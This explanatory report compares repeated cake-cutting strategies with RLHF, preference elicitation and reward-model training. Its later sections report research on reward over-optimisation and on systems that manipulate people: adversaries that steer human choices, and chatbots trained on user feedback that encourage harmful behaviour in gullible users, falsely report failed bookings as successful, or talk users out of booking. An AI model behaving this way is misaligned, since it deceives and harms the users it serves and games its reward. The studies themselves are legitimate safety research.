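The last row is the worst for the two players combined. Both do better when each tends to get the part of the cake they value more, and Bob gives that up by alternating. Both would prefer a steady cut at 0.60, which also gives an equal outcome.

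Bob loses most by using the interval strategy if Alice was never going to exploit him. Suppose she cuts at 1/2 in all 10,000 rounds. A myopic Bob would collect 7,500, but with the interval strategy he takes each piece 5,000 times and collects 5,000. Alice gets 5,000 either way. Bob's regret is 2,500 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so Alice's guarantees against a chooser with limited regret do not apply to him.

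Brânzei and colleagues compare this kind of play to spiteful bidding in auctions, where a bidder is worse off if the other bidders are too satisfied. A Bob who cares only about his own cake has little reason to play this way from the start, but he might use it as a threat. Once Alice is taking nearly all the surplus, switching to the interval strategy lowers his payoff by at most about 0.01 a round beyond what he has already lost, and lowers hers by about 0.16.

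### How Alice can hold Bob to half

Alice has a harder task because Bob chooses last and she does not know what he values. Her strategy relies on Blackwell approachability, a method for steering several running averages at once. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) studied repeated games in which each round produces a list of numbers instead of a single payoff. Under the standard definition, given in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a target set of lists is approachable if a player has a strategy that brings the average list as close to the set as desired over time, whatever the opponent does.

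The average matters because a player usually can't hit the target in a single round. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) contrasts this with games whose payoff is a single number, where a player can guarantee the game's value in one round.

In the cake game, Alice lists imaginary Bobs with different tastes. After each round, she calculates how much each of them would have valued the piece the real Bob took. She aims for an average of no more than 1/2 for every imaginary Bob. If she succeeds and one of them has tastes close enough to the real Bob's, the real Bob averages at most slightly more than 1/2.

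To choose each cut, she considers the imaginary Bobs who are currently above 1/2, giving more weight to those further above. She cuts where the left piece is worth half the cake to this group on a weighted average, so the right piece is worth half too. Such a cut always exists because the left piece's value rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the cut moves from the left end of the cake to the right. Whichever piece the real Bob takes, the new round pulls the group's average down towards 1/2.

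A list of two imaginary Bobs is enough to show the first few steps. One has the same tastes as the Bob in the main example, and the other values the cake uniformly.

- In round 1 Alice cuts at 1/2 and the real Bob takes the right piece. It is worth 0.75 to the first imaginary Bob and 0.50 to the second.
- Only the first is above 1/2, so in round 2 she cuts at his midpoint, 2/3. Suppose the real Bob takes the left piece. The averages are now 0.625 and 0.583.
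- Both are above 1/2, the first by more. In round 3 she cuts at about 0.615, which is between their midpoints and closer to the first one's.

Blackwell's original construction covers a finite number of types, but Bob's density could be any of infinitely many. Brânzei and colleagues handle this with an infinite list that contains a close approximation to every possible Bob, giving smaller weights to entries further down. Near the top they also put a Bob with exactly Alice's tastes. In each round, his value for his share and Alice's value for hers add up to the whole cake, so holding him to half guarantees her half.

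Her own share is safe fairly soon. After t rounds she averages at least 1/2 − 4/√(t−1), or 0.46 after 10,000 rounds. The limit on Bob is far weaker, because the list needs an enormous number of entries to approximate him well. He averages at most

1/2 + (5Δ + 11)/ln(2t/5).

With Δ at 1.5, this bound is about 2.7 after 10,000 rounds, although he can never get more than 1. It drops below 1 only after about 30 quadrillion rounds. Alice's strategy may limit what he gets much sooner in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

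A myopic Bob does no better against this Alice than against one who exploits him. He never takes less than half, so she can bring his average down to half only by cutting closer and closer to his midpoint. In the main example, her cuts gather around 2/3, and in the long run he takes each side equally often. Bob averages 0.50. Alice gets about 0.667 in half the rounds and about 0.333 in the others, so she also averages about 0.50 and gives up what she would have gained by exploiting him.

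### Choosing without seeing the cut

In the simultaneous game, Bob can't use the interval strategy, because he has to name a side before he knows which interval the cut is in. He can toss a coin instead. Wherever the other player cuts, Bob is equally likely to get either piece, and the two pieces together are worth 1 to each player, so both expect 1/2.

The coin toss protects Bob only in expectation. If Alice cuts at 1 every time, he gets either the whole cake or nothing in each round, but over 10,000 rounds his average would fall between 0.49 and 0.51 about 95% of the time. A coin would work equally well, on average, in the game where he sees the cut first. The interval strategy gives a certain result instead of a probable one, and Brânzei and colleagues describe it as a version of the coin toss with the randomness removed.

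Alice's strategy works in the simultaneous game without any change, since she never needs to know which side Bob will take.

The players can also end up with half each without trying to, if both use fictitious play, a learning rule that George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player assumes that the other will keep choosing with the same frequencies as in the past, and makes the best reply. Alice cuts at 1 if Bob has said "right" more often than "left", and at 0 if he has said "left" more often. She is indifferent between cuts only when the counts are equal. Bob chooses the side that would have been worth more to him on average over all her past cuts.

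Suppose Alice first cuts at 1/2 and Bob from the main example says "right". She expects him to say it again, so she cuts at 1 in round 2. He does say "right" and gets nothing. Her two cuts make the left side look better to him, so he says "left" in rounds 3 and 4. She is still cutting at 1, so he gets the whole cake both times. He has then said "left" and "right" twice each, and she can cut anywhere.

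Theorem 4 shows that both averages converge to 1/2, however the players break ties. After T rounds, where T is at least 5, Bob's average is within √10/√T of 1/2 and Alice's is within twice that. Over 10,000 rounds these margins are about 0.03 and 0.06.

In most rounds, one player gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing, and the winning streaks can lengthen as the game goes on. Cuts inside the cake become rare, so the surplus disappears here too, and the combined payoff settles at about 1 per round.

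### Forced cuts

All these strategies even out the division by making someone ignore a difference in tastes. But changing the rules can protect Bob even if he keeps taking his favourite piece. Tamuz and colleagues designed such rules for a chooser who may face a different cutter each day, where every cutter has seen all the earlier cuts and choices.

A protocol is non-exploitable if the cutter can never tell from past divisions and the myopic chooser's responses which piece he will take today, however she divides the cake. A cautious cutter can then do no better than divide it equally by her own measure.

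In forced-cut protocols, the rules set some of the cuts. These cuts divide the cake into segments, and the cutter must make one cut in each. The rules also determine how the resulting slices form two pieces.

One protocol for an ordinary one-dimensional cake works as follows.

1. On the first day the forced cut is at 0.5.
2. The cutter makes one cut to the left of the forced cut and one to the right, which gives four slices. The first and third slices form one piece, and the second and fourth form the other.
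3. The chooser takes the piece he prefers.
4. The next day's forced cut goes in the middle of a stretch of cake that has been in every piece he has taken so far. Each new piece then contains part of that stretch.

Suppose the cutters value the cake uniformly and the chooser is the Bob of the main example.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced cut | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cutter's own cuts | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.35 and 0.85 |
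| First piece, to Bob | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Second piece, to Bob | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Bob takes | first | second |
| Cutter gets | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After day 1, the stretch from 0.5 to 0.9 is in every piece Bob has taken, so the rules put the next forced cut at 0.7. The second cutter knows Bob likes something in the first piece from day 1. But she cannot tell from that choice whether most of his value is just to the left of 0.7, in which case he would take her second piece, or just to the right, in which case he would take her first. On day 3 the forced cut moves to 0.6.

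The forced cuts restore the chooser's usual advantage, so Bob gets 0.65 and 0.60 here, well above the half that the interval strategy would give him. The cutters get only 0.50, so the result is not equitable by Brânzei and colleagues' standard.

Tamuz and colleagues add that such a chooser has no reason to lie, but they assume that all the players are cautious. In the protocol above, Bob's choice still affects where the next forced cut goes, so a chooser who could predict later cutters' responses might gain by lying.

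The protection also rules out only gains that the cutter can be sure of. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) describes it as stopping a risk-averse cutter from profiting from past interactions. A cutter willing to gamble can still use Bob's record to judge which piece he will probably take.

The proof also allows Bob to have very extreme tastes. In the proof, his choices are explained by more than half of his value lying in the stretch common to every piece he has chosen. That stretch shrinks by at least half every day, so after 20 days it is less than a millionth of the cake. If a cutter knows that Bob's density never exceeds 1.5, then she knows that half of his value takes up at least a third of the cake, and she can rule out that explanation after two days in the example. Other tastes might still fit his choices, but the proof no longer guarantees that any do.

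### How many cuts the rules need

Protocols differ in how many cuts they need and in whether the forced cuts depend on what happened earlier. The table counts all cuts, both forced and chosen, over n days.

| Cake | How the rules restrict the cuts | Cuts per day | Total for 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Each day's forced cuts repeat all of the previous day's cuts | 2ᵗ − 1 on day t | 2,036 |
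| One-dimensional | One forced cut, placed according to earlier choices | 3 | 30 |
| One-dimensional | n forced cuts, fixed in advance | 2n + 1 | 210 |
| Two-dimensional | One forced cut, fixed in advance | 3 | 30 |
| At least n dimensions | No forced cuts, but each cut must cross all earlier ones at right angles | 1 | 10 |

Rules fixed in advance are easier to announce and check, but they need more cuts on a one-dimensional cake. Tamuz and colleagues prove that no such protocol can use a constant average number of cuts per day and remain non-exploitable however long it runs.

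If there are few cuts a day and enough days, two days must have the same number of cuts and the same rule for grouping the slices. The proof uses two such days where the cutter can make a piece out of thin slices on the earlier day and a piece containing all of those slices on the later day. If the chooser took the thin slices, he will certainly take the larger piece.

This impossibility result has little bearing on games of realistic length. With an average of three cuts a day, the proof applies only after 2²²⁸ days. The proof also relies on a strict definition, under which one possible course of play is enough to make a protocol exploitable. Most choosers would refuse a piece made of thin slices, and the later cutter would then have no certainty to exploit.

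### Taking turns

A simpler rule would have Alice and Bob swap roles each day. In the published version of their paper, Brânzei and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

In the main example, swapping roles appears to give both players more than half on average. If both are cautious, Alice gets 0.50 when she cuts and 0.667 when Bob cuts at his midpoint, an average of about 0.583. Bob gets 0.50 as cutter and 0.75 as chooser, an average of 0.625. If each instead learns the other's midpoint and exploits it when cutting, Alice gets 0.667 and Bob gets 0.75 as cutter, and each gets 0.50 as chooser, so their averages stay the same. But neither calculation includes deception, and if Bob plans ahead, he might hide his midpoint of 2/3 by cutting elsewhere.

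## How do AI systems learn from pairwise judgements, and where does the comparison with cake-cutting hold?

In her binary search, Alice treats each of Bob's choices as certain information about his midpoint. People who rate an AI's answers are less consistent than Bob. The same person may prefer one answer today and the other tomorrow, and two people often disagree. Developers therefore treat a pairwise judgement as uncertain evidence of how much better one answer is, and they need a formula that relates the judgement to the difference in quality.

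### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

With equal scores the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in 75%. A 75% preference means odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a lead of about 1.1, so A leads C by about 2.2. The formula then predicts that people would prefer A to C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

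A chooser who sometimes errs in this way reveals more than a consistent one. Suppose Bob follows the formula, and the score of each piece is ten times its value to him. He would take the right-hand piece 99% of the time at a cut of 0.5, 78% of the time at 0.625 and 58% at 0.65625. If Alice knew how noisy his choices were, she could repeat each cut and work out how strongly he preferred one piece.

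A reward model extends the scores to answers that nobody has rated. It is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The developer adjusts the network until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the judgements people made. According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), training often takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of judgements, and the standard method fits a single set of scores to everyone's judgements.

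### Training against the scores

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the next stage of RLHF as a loop.

1. The AI system writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty if the system has drifted far from a reference model, usually a copy of the system from before this stage.
4. A learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the loop starts again.

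No person takes part in this loop. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers train a reward model to use in place of human raters because the system produces far too many answers for people to rate as it learns.

Direct preference methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the system is to give it than the reference model is. Suppose training doubles the probability of the answer a person chose and halves that of the one they rejected. Leaving out a scaling constant, the odds in favour of the chosen answer are then 4 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry probability is 80%. Training changes the system itself until such probabilities fit the judgements.

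### A binary search on people

In the simplest version of RLHF, raters compare whatever answers the system happens to write. A learner that chooses which pairs they compare can learn from far fewer judgements, and if it needs to find only one number, it can use a method close to Alice's.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried this with ten people. Each participant repeatedly saw the results of two computer programs that diagnose cancer and chose the one they preferred. A program that labels more patients as high-risk catches more cancers but also alarms more healthy people. Ali and colleagues wanted to know how much weight each person gave to correctly clearing a healthy patient, compared with correctly detecting a cancer. Each weight has its own best cutoff for labelling a patient high-risk, so they searched for the person's ideal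 cutoff.

Alice can halve her interval with one answer, but this search needs four answers to halve its range. People should like a cutoff less the further it is from their ideal in either direction, so a single comparison may not show which half of the range contains the ideal. The program therefore takes five evenly spaced cutoffs, compares each neighbouring pair, and keeps the half of the range around the favourite. It stops when the range is no wider than 0.05, which takes five halvings, or 20 comparisons.

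Eight of the ten participants gave at least 0.859 of the total weight to detecting cancers. At 0.859, a detected cancer counts about six times as much as a correctly cleared patient. None of them could say with full confidence how much worse one error was than the other, so the search produced a number they could not easily have given themselves.

The program then showed each person 15 random pairs without telling them that the search was over. The recovered weights predicted 91% of these choices on average, and 73% for the least predictable person. Ali and colleagues did not compare this with a simpler method, and roughly assuming that everyone cares mostly about catching cancers might also have predicted the choices well.

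In theory, greater precision takes few extra comparisons. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, proves that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and that no method can improve on this rate. Each further halving of the error takes four more comparisons.

### Searching in many dimensions

Most tastes involve more than one trade-off. A common approach is to describe each answer by a list of features and each person by a list of weights, one for each feature. The answer's score for that person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. If the person prefers one answer to another, the learner can rule out every set of weights that would give the other answer a higher score.

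One test in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes food by how spicy and how plant-based it is. A person's taste can be drawn as a direction on a compass, with spicier food to the east and more plant-based food to the north. If he prefers the spicier of two dishes that are otherwise alike, his direction is in the eastern half. If he also prefers the more plant-based of two equally spicy dishes, it is in the north-east quarter. Choosing between a spicier dish and a more plant-based one then narrows the range to an eighth of the compass. After seven such answers in total, the range is less than three degrees wide.

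Each comparison halves the range only if the learner can't predict which answer the person will prefer. Shenfeld and colleagues choose the pair for which the person's preference is most uncertain, given the remaining sets of weights. Pădurean and colleagues compare the answer that currently looks best with the one that could still beat it by the most, and stop when no rival could be better by more than a small margin.

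Pădurean and colleagues also assume every judgement is correct, so they discard any weights that contradict even one. A single mistake can therefore rule out the right answer, as it can in Alice's search. They accept this risk because their sessions are short, and a version that allows for mistakes narrows the range much more slowly. If contradictory judgements leave no weights, the program uses the weights that fit them best.

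Some questions are much harder to answer than others, which matters because people make mistakes. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that needs to know how fast its passenger likes to merge into traffic. If the preferred speed could be anything from 20 to 30 mph, a naive program might ask the passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph. The answer would halve the range if the passenger could tell the difference. A choice between 22 and 28 mph would also halve the range, and most people could answer it.

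Bıyık and colleagues therefore look for questions where the system can't confidently predict the person's choice but predicts that the person will be sure of it. Alice's cuts usually have this property already, because Bob finds a cut hard to judge only when it is close to his midpoint.

Telling people what to look for can also help. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a robot that first learns from demonstrations and then asks about what they left unclear. In simulations with few questions, this method did up to 30.8% better than the standard way of choosing questions. In a study with people, the robot learned their preferences more accurately when it also explained which features they should compare.

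### How few answers are enough

Several recent studies have fitted a model to one person using a few dozen answers or fewer. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the results of different policies for allocating donor hearts. The policies differed in six ways, including the years of life gained and the share of disadvantaged patients who received a transplant. The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The fitted weights then predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten random questions, or 80.0% when excluding the pairs they called too close to decide.

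These numbers are small because six weights describe the whole preference. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of weights and ε is the permitted error. With six weights and their error of 0.05, that is about 26, ignoring constants and using a base-2 logarithm. If they assumed only that people prefer more of each good thing, the number could grow exponentially with d. In simulations with noisy answers, a method that runs a separate binary search for each weight lost the most accuracy.

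Shenfeld and colleagues tailored the style of an AI's answers to each of 28 volunteers. They first used simulated users to learn a few basic dimensions of taste, such as formal against informal. Each volunteer then compared 15 pairs of answers, and the program used these choices to estimate how much weight the volunteer gave each dimension. In another 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to the standard one from GPT-4o 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. In a separate test, 15 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

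Pădurean and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 960 people. The program wrote 20 possible replies to a question about food, or made 40 images for a design request, and used pairwise judgements to find the one each person liked best. The table shows how often people who followed their own tastes preferred the final choice to the AI's default answer.

| Task | Questions | Final choice made at random | After random questions | After chosen questions |
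|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 44% | 73% | 79% |
| Food | 10 | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Images | 10 | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Images | 20 | 42% | 79% | 82% |

Asking people any questions at all helped a great deal, while choosing which questions to ask helped less. For images, the differences are smaller than the standard errors of three to four percentage points. The participants also judged advice about dinner before anyone had cooked the meal, so the experiment measured what appealed to them at the time.

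Ten answers were enough, even though the program described each food reply by 64 features, because it only had to find the best of 20 replies rather than learn all 64 weights. In principle, five yes-or-no answers can single out one item from 20. Alice's one-cut search has the same advantage.

A learner can also start from what it knows about other people. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) describes a method that represents a new user as one of many AI-generated characters and chooses questions that show which character fits best. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first learns which preferences tend to go together, then asks each simulated user directly about five of them instead of showing pairs of answers. The system achieved 77% to 87% of the improvement possible with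 the user's full list of preferences.

But using the average preferences of other users, without asking any questions, achieved 72% to 82%. Choosing questions adaptively rather than at random saved only about one question per user. Most of the system's success in this study came from existing data about other users.

### Cake-cutting and AI training compared

These methods differ from one another as well as from the cake game. The table separates standard RLHF, which trains a reward model on pooled judgements, from systems that question one user to adapt to that user.

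| | Cake-cutting | Standard RLHF | Fitting one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the two options? | Alice, with a view to what she will learn | The developer, often by sampling answers from the system | The system, often to learn as much as possible |
| Is the choice itself the payoff? | Yes, the players eat the pieces | No, it is training data | Mostly data, though the user may need the answers he is comparing |
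| Does the learner have interests of its own? | Yes, she wants cake | Training aims at the reward model's score; the developer may have other aims | The stated aim is to satisfy the user; the provider may have other aims |
| Are preferences fixed? | Yes, by assumption | The model assumes one fixed set of scores for everybody | Usually assumed to be fixed for the session |
| How many rounds does one person answer? | T, which may be millions | A share of a pool of thousands or more | 5 to 74 in the studies above |
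| Does the learner plan across rounds? | Yes, she searches now to gain later | Not in choosing pairs, if it samples them at random | Usually one question ahead |

Personalisation is closer to the cake game when users compare answers as part of the service. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study a tutoring system that answers every question in two different styles and asks the student to choose. A poor answer wastes the student's time even if his choice is informative, so they count how far both answers fall short of the best one available. Even a system with perfect information about the student's preferences has some shortfall, because it has to show a second answer alongside the best one.

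In tests with simulated students who each asked 24 questions, the method removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing two random styles. Like Alice, this tutor has to balance learning against doing well now. But when the tutor does badly, the student loses too, whereas Alice's bad cuts during her search often leave Bob with more.

The two settings also differ greatly in the number of rounds. Alice's slower search, which works even if the chooser lies, uses thousands of cuts. In the transplant study, people who gave up before the end did so after 8.3 questions on average. A system that questions one person can't repeat every question a thousand times to average out mistakes, but it also has less time to use what it learns against that person.

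### No cake to divide

In standard RLHF, the system gains nothing by withholding a good answer from the rater, because it has no use for the answer itself. If its score matches what the rater really wants, learning more about his tastes leads to better answers.

The same would be true in the cake game if Alice cared only about Bob. She would cut at 0 and let him take everything. She wouldn't need to learn his tastes, because he prefers the whole cake to any part of it. An AI system does need to learn people's tastes, because no single answer suits everyone.

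Learning becomes harmful when the system pursues something that conflicts with the person's interests. Suppose a company makes more money from short, cheap answers but loses customers if the answers get too bad. It could use customers' choices to find the worst answer each of them would still accept. That answer would play the same role as Bob's midpoint, and the company would keep nearly all the surplus. The company could use the same search that a well-meaning assistant uses to find each customer's favourite answer.

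Pooling judgements also puts most raters in a different position from Bob's. Suppose 70 of 100 raters always prefer short answers and 30 always prefer long ones. The Bradley-Terry model gives short answers a lead of 0.85, exactly as it would if every rater chose them 70% of the time. The reward model can't distinguish these two cases unless its data identify who made each judgement, and a system trained on it will tend to give everybody short answers. That system can't cut at each person's midpoint, because it never learns where that is, but the 30 who prefer long answers still lose out. Shenfeld and colleagues criticise standard RLHF for ignoring these differences, but a system that learns each person's tastes also restores the one-to-one relationship that Alice exploits.

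### The reward model as a chooser

A reward model resembles a myopic chooser more closely than any person does. Once the developer has frozen it, it gives the same answer the same score every time. It does not plan ahead, and the training program can query it millions of times. It also returns a number for each answer, which is more information than Alice gets from Bob. The work on reward models discussed below examines what happens when a learner has access to such a chooser, though it does not make the comparison with cake-cutting.

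Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much real improvement a system can get from a reward model. They used a large AI model instead of people to judge pairs of answers, so that they could check the true quality of every answer. The model judged up to 300,000 pairs, which would take a person 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each. They trained smaller reward models on these judgements and selected answers that scored well.

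They found that the improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of judgements and K measures how far the system may drift from its original behaviour. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the judgements can do no more than help the system pick the best of those. Suppose 1% of the rated answers are relevant to a given prompt. In their theoretical model, increasing the number of judgements from 300,000 to 30 million then raises the upper limit on improvement by only about 24%.

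If K is much larger than log M, the system can optimise for high scores further than the judgements justify. It may then find answers that the reward model rates highly but people do not, a failure called over-optimisation.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a system that can give three answers, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and rarely gives the third. The reward model's score is weighted 60% on true quality and 40% on a misleading feature, which is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score.

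Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original probabilities.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 14% | less than 1% | 86% | 0.47 |

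Moderate training helps because the score correctly ranks the two common answers. Strong training does harm because it makes a rare mistake common.

The same rise and fall appears in real training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a system was trained to answer medical questions using scores from a grader that applied written criteria, not from a reward model trained on pairwise judgements. Its true score on a separate set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then declined, and was still below that peak after 600 steps. The score it was training on kept rising, to 72%.

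Direct preference methods such as DPO leave out the reward model but still fit the system to a limited set of judgements. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they deteriorate in much the same way as methods with a reward model when the system is allowed to drift far enough.

However, an imperfect score does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that rates every answer too highly by the same amount still ranks them all correctly. Training does harm only if the errors favour the wrong answers.

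When Alice exploits Bob, he gets less by his own measure, and her success depends on learning his preferences correctly. Over-optimisation instead keeps raising the reward model's scores while harming the people whose judgements the model imitates, because the model learned their preferences incorrectly.

Developers can correct some of these errors by collecting new judgements on the system's latest answers and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this in simulations, again with a stronger model in place of people. Each round of retraining reduced over-optimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

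## Have learning systems been shown to exploit people's immediate choices?

In repeated cake-cutting, Alice exploits Bob by first learning his preferences from his choices, then using them to get more cake for herself. An AI system can also benefit when people rate its answers before they know the outcome, and it may not need to know their individual tastes to do so. Most experiments test only one of these behaviors, and many use simulated people.

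### Steering people in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program, which they call an adversary, to steer people's choices. Participants chose repeatedly between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned them one cent or nothing. The adversary was trained to make them pick one square, a target the researchers had selected in advance, as often as possible. Before each choice, it set which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't simply make the target pay more.

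Training the adversary on people directly would have taken too long, so Dezfouli and colleagues worked in three steps.

1. They fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The network learned to predict a person's next choice from his earlier choices and rewards.
2. They trained the adversary by letting it play against this network many times.
3. They tested it on 157 new people. As each person played, the network followed his choices and gave the adversary a running summary of his history.

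The participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. In simulations against the network, the adversary usually began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the network had settled on the target, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the network was unlikely to pick that square, so the network rarely received them. If the network switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

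The adversary needed an accurate model of the chooser. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary trained on human data against a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55% of the time. An adversary trained on that algorithm got it to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose the target only 58% of the time.

This experiment tests inference more than exploitation. The adversary predicted how each person would respond to rewards, but it didn't need to learn what they valued, because everyone was playing for the same small cash rewards. Being steered toward the target didn't necessarily cost people money either. Someone who picked the target every time would have earned 25 cents, the same as the average from choosing by coin toss.

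In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared based on how people generally behave, without seeing the responses of the people it played against. Those 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols appeared at random.

The third task, a trust game, is closer to Alice's strategy. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units, each worth a real cent, and decided how many to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which could return all, some or none of it. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, played 209 people. It returned a large share at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

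A second adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, played 155 people and left a smaller gap than either of the others. When someone invested 10 units, the adversary received 30 and returned about 30% of them, so both players ended the round with roughly 20. The same method could therefore help people or take advantage of them, depending on the goal its designers gave it.

Like Alice, the profit-seeking adversary accepted less early on to take more later. But its early repayments gained the investor's trust, whereas Alice uses her early cuts to learn about Bob. Unlike Bob, the investor also had to decide before he knew how much he would get back.

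*Attractor Inversion*, a follow-up presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examines how the steering works in the first two tasks. George, Iyer and colleagues fitted a network with only four internal units to people's choices, then calculated where its preference would settle if the same experience kept repeating. With an adversary, the settling point after unrewarded choices of one square shifted from log-odds of −0.24 to +1.11 (about 44% to 75%). The settling points after rewarded choices did not shift significantly. This suggests that the adversary mainly changed how people responded to unrewarded choices, which fits its tactic of hiding the other square's rewards.

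George and colleagues also found that a person's pattern of choices without an adversary predicted their susceptibility to the steering, with a correlation of −0.60. If they measured susceptibility as the change from those same choices, measurement error alone would produce some of this correlation. Another abstract of *Attractor Inversion* proposes using the method to audit systems for covert steering. In that abstract, the adversary reshapes the entire pattern of preferences, while in George and colleagues' version it changes only particular parts. The interpretation is therefore less settled than the original finding that people chose the target more often.

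### Chatbots that single out gullible users

A chatbot can look for a different kind of weakness, a user's approval of answers that harm him. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Most of their experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

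In one setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs and asked the chatbot for support. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The others rewarded sensible advice. A short description with each conversation suggested that the user was either dependent and easily convinced or able to make his own decisions.

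In the most demanding version, only 2% of the users were gameable. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and still gave appropriate advice to the rest. No one had told it to look for gullible people. Harmful encouragement earned a thumbs-up only when the user's description indicated that they were gameable, so training made it more common only in those conversations. The same thing happened when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, as long as they differed in a way the chatbot could detect.

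The chatbot carried out both halves of Alice's strategy in a modified form. It learned from many users' ratings which kind of person would reward which answer, then recognised each new user's type from his description instead of testing him with a series of choices. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour.

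In another setting, a user asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that he couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Even a sensible user could be misled, because he had no way to check the outcome before he rated the answer.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent these behaviours.

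- They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful encouragement remained, but the chatbot did better on standard safety tests.
- They used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

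Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues decided in advance which ones would reward harm. The results show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues also explain that paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Raters who talk with the model themselves lose some of this protection, because their messages contain clues about them.

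Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled. The study found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince people that wrong answers to factual and programming questions are correct.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

The television example comes from a larger experiment by Liang and colleagues, who trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on ratings from simulated customers. The customers rated one version as soon as the conversation ended and the other after seeing a simulated outcome.

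Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 real people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about three products whose features were hidden. Participants decided whether to buy one and then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

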